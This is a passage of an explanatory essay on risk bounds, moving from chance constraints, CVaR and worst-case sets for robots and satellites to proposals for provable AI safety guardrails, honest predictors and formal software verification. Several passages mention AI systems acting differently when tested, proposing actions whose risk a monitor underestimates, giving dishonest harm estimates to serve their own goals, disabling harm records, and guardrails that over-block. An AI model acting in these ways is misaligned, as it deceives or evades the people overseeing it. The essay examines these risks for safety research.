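Charnes and Cooper defended their method in a *Response* (1983), which called the critics' example artificial and their analysis of it wrong. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, answered that this point was "only tangential" to their argument. A better defence of chance constraints is that q is often unknown. The heating-oil company, for example, had a policy of supplying its customers but had not set a price on failing to supply them. A planner can also set separate probability limits, such as 1% for a graze and one in a million for a crash.

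### Coherent risk measures

In robotics, Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that a measure of risk should satisfy a set of axioms. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists the four that define a coherent risk measure. If Z and Z′ are uncertain costs and ρ is the measure, they are:

- Monotonicity: if Z is never higher than Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost a raises the risk by a.
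- Positive homogeneity: for λ > 0, multiplying every cost by λ multiplies the risk by λ.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

A chance constraint limits a quantile of the cost, and quantiles can violate the fourth axiom. Suppose a robot faces two independent hazards, each of which causes damage of 100 with probability 4%. With ε = 5%, the quantile for each hazard alone is 0. The probability of at least one accident is 7.8%, so the quantile for the total damage is 100, even though the two separate quantiles add up to 0.

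CVaR, the average over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, is coherent. It is 80 for each hazard and 103 for both together. It also accounts for severity, so a crash counts for more than a graze.

Every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/ε times as likely as the planner's model does. CVaR therefore gives some protection against a wrong model, but only for outcomes to which the model gives nonzero probability.

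Coherent risk measures require more knowledge than a chance constraint does. The planner has to put a number on the damage in every case, including a death or a lost spacecraft. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the damage over the worst cases, also depends on how bad those cases can get, where data is scarcest. If the damage has tails as heavy as those of a Cauchy distribution, CVaR is infinite.

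### Guessed tails and shared causes

With normally distributed errors, the corridor robot is past a wall about 15 times in a million steps. If one error in a thousand instead comes from a normal distribution three times as wide, the rate rises to about 160 in a million. A thousand recorded errors would include about one from the wider distribution, and it would probably look ordinary, so a planner can't determine from the records which rate is right.

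The planner should also consider the chance that the whole model is wrong. If this has probability q, and the risk is p under the model and r otherwise, the total risk is

(1 − q)p + qr.

If p is one in a million and q and r are both 1%, the total is about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the computed risk, and lowering p further barely reduces the total.

Hejduk and Snow mention questionable satellite tracking data and poor space weather forecasts, which can add errors that the stated uncertainty doesn't fully include. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) adds that common shortcuts in the calculation can cause errors in a small fraction of passes.

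Shared causes of failure matter most in systems with back-ups. If three sensors each fail on one trip in a thousand, independently, all three fail together on one trip in a billion. If they share a power supply that fails on one trip in 100,000, they fail together ten thousand times as often. Boole's inequality doesn't help here, because it bounds the chance that at least one sensor fails, not the chance that all three do.

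Averaging has a similar weakness. If four position readings have independent errors of 10 cm each, their average has an error of 5 cm. If the error comes from a map that all four sensors use, the average is still wrong by 10 cm. Errors that persist from step to step also don't cancel, which is why a sloping floor made the robot's trips fail about eight times as often as promised.

A shared cause can also make a computed uncertainty too large. According to NASA's handbook, the position errors of two satellites can be correlated. If each position has a standard deviation of 100 m in some direction and the errors are independent, the distance between the satellites in that direction has a standard deviation of 141 m. That figure falls to zero if the two errors are always equal, and rises to 200 m if they are always equal and opposite.

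### Who chooses ε?

A fleet of 1,000 robots making ten trips a day each completes a million trips in 100 days. If the risk of an accident is one in a million per trip, the expected number of accidents over those 100 days is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. We therefore need to know how many trips there will be to judge whether a limit per trip keeps the total risk small.

NASA's level of 1 in 10,000 applies to each pass. The handbook says that the right level depends on the operator's tolerance for risk and on how many passes they can handle. It describes 1 in 10,000 as a value that the industry has converged on and that has balanced safety against disruption to missions. For launches, it gives examples of stricter limits: one in a million for a collision with a crewed spacecraft and 1 in 100,000 for other working satellites. Elkantassi and colleagues write that such thresholds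 evolved with little formal thought about how to set them.

As in the grid example, moving a satellite at a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 makes sense if a collision costs at least 10,000 times as much as the manoeuvre. The operator decides whether to move, but others share the loss, because debris from a collision endangers every satellite in nearby orbits.

The threshold concentrates effort where most of the computed risk is. The average collision probability in Elkantassi and colleagues' data implies about 1.4 expected collisions over all 76,225 passes. Their summary statistics imply that the 0.4% of passes with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 account for more than two thirds of this total. This is a good argument for the current rule, provided the computed probabilities are right on average.

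### Worst-case sets have the same problem

A worst-case guarantee requires choosing a disturbance set W. Physical limits sometimes determine its bounds, since a valve can't open past fully open. Otherwise the bounds are estimates, and poor data can make them too small as well.

Suppose a planner uses the largest push recorded so far as the bound. For the corridor robot, that bound is typically about 0.18 m after ten pushes and 0.34 m after a thousand. A planner with less data therefore assumes smaller pushes and gets a larger safe set. Even after a thousand pushes, there is a 9% chance that at least one of the next 100 will exceed the bound. The planner can add a margin to allow for limited data, but too large a margin leads to the constant manoeuvres that NASA wanted to avoid.

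The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after a disturbance exceeds the bound. Suppose the usual robot and the unstable one from earlier, whose uncorrected errors grow by 20% per step and which can correct at most 0.3 m, are in the same corridor. Both are safe against pushes of up to 0.25 m if they start on the centre line. Each starts there and gets one push of 0.35 m, followed by pushes of 0.25 m in the same direction. Although only the first push exceeds the bound, the unstable robot hits the wall within six more steps, while the usual robot never reaches it.

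The strongest argument for worst-case sets is that they need no assumptions about the tails or independence of disturbances inside W. If every disturbance stays in W, the plan already accounts for a hidden fault that pushes the robot the same way at every step, and a million trips are as safe as one. If the robot can measure its pushes, it can also detect one that exceeds the bound and slow down, whereas a wrong probability can go unnoticed for many trips.

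Defenders of chance constraints can answer that choosing W implicitly chooses an ε. A planner who sets the bound at 0.25 m instead of 0.34 m has decided how often the guarantee won't apply. Stating that frequency lets others check it against records and add it up over a fleet.

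## Can such bounds be given for general-purpose AI systems?

Engineers can write down a corridor robot's state and measure its distance to the wall. A general-purpose AI system writes code, sends messages and gives advice. What happens next depends on how people and computers respond, and nobody has an equation f that describes this.

Developers therefore rely mainly on testing, which takes about 3/ε runs without a failure to support a limit of ε on the probability of failure. The runs must also resemble later use, and a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason why tests alone can't support strong guarantees for advanced AI. They propose instead Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of methods that apply the model-based approach of control engineering to AI.

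### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may give a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes exact with unlimited computation. The AI system can remain a black box, like the controller behind a safety filter.

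The world model should be conservative where that is feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
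| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The learned world models in robots' safety filters are at level 1. One system can mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of society.

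People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable, so they suggest making people part of the disturbance set, by giving each person a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against all of them. This works well for a pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s, because a robot can avoid the area within 2 m of the pedestrian, which is as far as they can get in a second. It works less well for a chatbot that answers chemistry questions. Hardly any useful answer passes if the set includes everything a reader could do with it, such as making a poison, but the model isn't conservative if the set leaves that out.

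Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker, because a model can be good enough to find one plan that works without covering every way harm could occur, as a safety proof requires.

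### Asking the most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem of not knowing which world model is right to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The highest harm probability that any member gives is never below the correct one, whereas a majority vote could be wrong. Some members are more credible than others, so the method should ignore those whose theories fit the data badly.

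Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it with every observation to give a posterior probability. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and four theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 30% |
| D | 2% | 50% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 4.6%, so a guardrail that limits this average to 5% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues prove two results that support more cautious rules.

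Their Proposition 3.3 uses the theory for which the posterior times the harm probability is largest. Here that is C, so the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm at 30% and reject the action. The proposition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that there are countably many distinct theories, and that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero. Under these assumptions, there is a finite number of observations after which the estimate is never below the true harm probability.

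The proof relies on the true theory having the highest posterior once there is enough data. If another theory still has a larger product of posterior and harm probability, its harm probability must be higher than the true theory's. The proposition doesn't give the number of observations needed. An agent's observations are also rarely independent draws from one distribution, because they depend on its own changing behaviour.

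Proposition 4.5 doesn't require independent observations. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories kept. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps A and B but not C, because C's 8% posterior is less than a tenth of the 98% combined posterior. The estimate is then 2%, below the average. With α = 0.05, the guardrail also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 30%.

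Let p₀ be the true theory's prior and β the probability of misleading data. If α < βp₀, then with probability at least 1 − β, the estimate is at least the true probability of harm at every time and for every proposed action. This again requires countably many theories and p₀ > 0.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

Let p(t) be the posterior of the true theory at time t, and let W(t) = 1/p(t). If the next observation is z, Bayes' rule gives

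W(t+1) = W(t) · M(z) / P(z),

where P(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and M(z) is its average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Observations really occur with probability P(z), so the expected value of the ratio is

Σ P(z) · M(z)/P(z) = Σ M(z) ≤ 1,

with the sum over observations that are possible under the true theory. W therefore never rises on average. The supermartingale argument behind barrier functions now applies: W starts at 1/p₀, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(βp₀) is at most β. With probability at least 1 − β, the posterior of the true theory thus always stays above βp₀ and so above α. Since the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory always passes the test.

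A guardrail based on this result allows an action only if

P(harm | history, action, theory) ≤ δ for every theory in the set.

This is a chance constraint on each action, with the kept theories as its ambiguity set. (Bengio and colleagues write C for δ and δ for β.) Even if the guardrail is working properly, the risk accumulates over steps. If harm can occur only at the step when the agent acts, the probability of any harm in T steps is at most

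β + 1 − (1 − δ)^T.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and there is one hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average payout is the number of positions where both its list and the hidden list have a one. Each payout varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, one for each possible hidden list.

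The machine explodes and ends the episode if a payout exceeds a threshold, set at the average payout of the best arm in a typical episode. Pulling an arm with that average causes an explosion about half the time, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails at several limits δ.

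| Guardrail | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | The real probability of an explosion | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at 10% |
| Posterior average | The average over all theories | No deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at looser ones |
| Proposition 3.3 | The theory with the largest posterior times harm | Few deaths and little reward |
| Proposition 4.5 | The highest harm probability in the set | Depends strongly on α |

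With α close to 0, the last guardrail kept so many theories that it rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. Between these extremes, reward rose with α up to a point, but with a 10% limit, early deaths began to reduce it when α was high. At middling values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

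Even the guardrail that used the true risk of each action allowed many deaths at a 10% limit, because the limit applied to each action separately. If every action carries a 10% risk of death, the probability of dying within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Keeping the risk over a whole 25-step episode to 1% requires a limit of about 0.04% per action.

The experiment also shows how small α must be for the guarantee to hold. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. At larger α, in a separate test with randomly chosen arms, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms that exploded half the time, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The overall result was good because of the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less.

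### What if the true theory is missing?

In the bandit problem, the true theory is always one of the 1,024. For an AI system in the open world, nobody can check that the true theory is among those the system considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a set of notes on the bound, argues that this condition is circular, because verifying it would require showing that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. It adds that the bound guarantees nothing if the condition fails. The forum LessWrong rejected the notes under its rule against AI-written posts.

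The circularity is a fair criticism, and Bengio and colleagues state the condition openly. The second claim is slightly overstated, because with independent observations the posterior can still concentrate on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. This offers limited reassurance, since a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about harm.

The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories that make it biased in opposite directions. Suppose the probability of heads is 60% under the first theory and 40% under the second, and heads causes harm. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 tails over heads is ordinary, but it makes the second theory about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as the first. The guardrail will then drop the first theory and put the risk at 40%, although the true risk is 50%. Later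 tosses can reverse the ranking, and such reversals can keep happening however much data is collected.

Recorded data can also fail to distinguish harm from a record of harm. In one theory, H = 1 means that harm happened, while in another it means that someone recorded harm. Both theories make the same predictions as long as the records are right, so the data can't show which is correct. If an agent disables the recording, later data will fit the second theory better, even though it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper.

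### Caution that data can't remove

Suppose a pessimistic theory agrees with the true one about everything seen so far but predicts disaster if anyone opens a certain valve. As long as the valve stays shut, the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data the system collects. If the data rule out all other theories, the guardrail keeps the pessimistic one whenever its prior is more than about α times the true theory's. The guarantee needs a very small α, so even a quite implausible theory can block an action forever.

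Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as the first of their open problems. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from earlier work by Cohen and Hutter. If the mentor opens the valve and nothing happens, the pessimistic theory loses its support. But a mentor can demonstrate only what people are already willing to do, which limits the agent where it might be most useful.

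Computation is another obstacle. Computing exact posteriors over all theories of the world is infeasible, and finding the set for Proposition 4.5 is much harder than estimating the posterior. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious theories. They acknowledge that such a network will make errors, and that an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

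### Can a predictor have a goal of its own?

A neural network that estimates harm could also give dishonest estimates. If training gave it a goal, it might understate the risk of actions that serve that goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to make this unlikely.

Their predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. The training data separate facts from things people wrote. A measurement counts as a fact, but most text enters as "author A wrote X", and the predictor must estimate separately whether X is true. This encourages it to explain what people write instead of imitating their goals. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A developer who kept whichever of two versions gave better results in use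 would break this rule.

In use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if it would still cause a specified harm with too high a probability behind this guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are sorted by training loss, which measures how far each is from the honest posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. After training, the dangerous share at each level is therefore at most C · R, so the overall share is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

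The difficult part is showing that C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments rather than measurements. They argue that C is small because no training signal favours dangerous predictors, and that R should be small because a serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates. For example, if a plan needed 30 independent underestimates and a random predictor made each with probability one half, only about one predictor in a billion would make them all. But one shared bias could cause all 30. If one predictor in a thousand underestimated every risk, R would be at least one in a thousand.

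The guarantee is also relative to the posterior that the predictor is meant to match. Even an honest predictor will miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues leave this case out of scope, along with misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors.

### What counts as a state, and as harm?

All these bounds need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule "never give harmful advice" for a chatbot. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the reader and the world, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed world model. Requiring only that the chatbot not give advice it believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may no longer do so once a capable system optimises against it.

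Bengio and colleagues would instead describe harm in natural language and treat the possible interpretations of that description as part of the theories. The guardrail could then reject an action that is harmful under any plausible interpretation. This avoids committing to a single definition that could be wrong, but they still list turning such descriptions into usable probabilities as an open problem.

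General-purpose AI systems also have no agreed list of state variables. *AI Agents Should be Regulated (2025)* calls state-based methods impractical for existential risks because states in open-ended environments are hard to define or observe. It proposes limits on sequences of actions, which developers can define in advance and an agent can observe directly. These limits don't require a defined state, but they leave out much of the information a state would give about whether an action is safe. For example, a command that deletes a folder may be harmless on one computer and disastrous on another.

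Safety engineers face similar questions when they write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. They also state the operating conditions that the argument covers. If they draw the boundary too narrowly, nobody addresses some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. Long argues that for highly capable AI, these steps run into unsolved scientific problems in "agent foundations", the theory of what agents are and how they reason.

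The boundary between an AI agent and its environment is hard to draw when the agent can write and run new programs. Drawing it around only the original model treats those programs as environment, although the agent controls what they do. If the boundary instead includes everything the agent might create, nobody can list the system's parts in advance.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that almost every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the system should do, so the problem isn't specific to theirs. They also give examples of narrower specifications that engineers can write now, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens or that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. Such guarantees can hold however capable the AI is, because they limit the machine it would have to use.

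### Where proofs already work

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a research programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach and apply it to problems such as balancing an electricity grid. The method suits a grid because operators already have equations for power flow and explicit limits on each line, which makes the problem much more like the robot in its corridor than like a chatbot.

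Progress has been fastest in software. In 2024, proving even simple properties of a program took a great deal of specialised work, and Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project, run with the formal methods company Theorem, in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

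The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs large numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which must exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This is a worst-case guarantee in which the permitted inputs form the disturbance set and a formal model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system replaces f. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test individually.

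Another team has extended such work to x86 processors, which are more complicated and far more common. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the complete run of a program under Linux. The proof covers the compiled program rather than the source code, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

In these projects, AI did much of the verifier's work. Specialists in formal verification warn that the other two components, the model and the specification, are still hard to get right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a developer who asked a language model to formalise a piece of software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They welcome the result but say it doesn't show that the software is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.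 As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the model and specification well. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips those systems ran on. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row can change bits in the next row, an effect that a model of the processor's instructions leaves out.

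The software proofs also don't cover how Claude itself behaves. An agent can't crash a verified library with a malformed file of the permitted size, but it can still use the library to send a file to the wrong person. To rule that out, someone would have to specify who the right person is.
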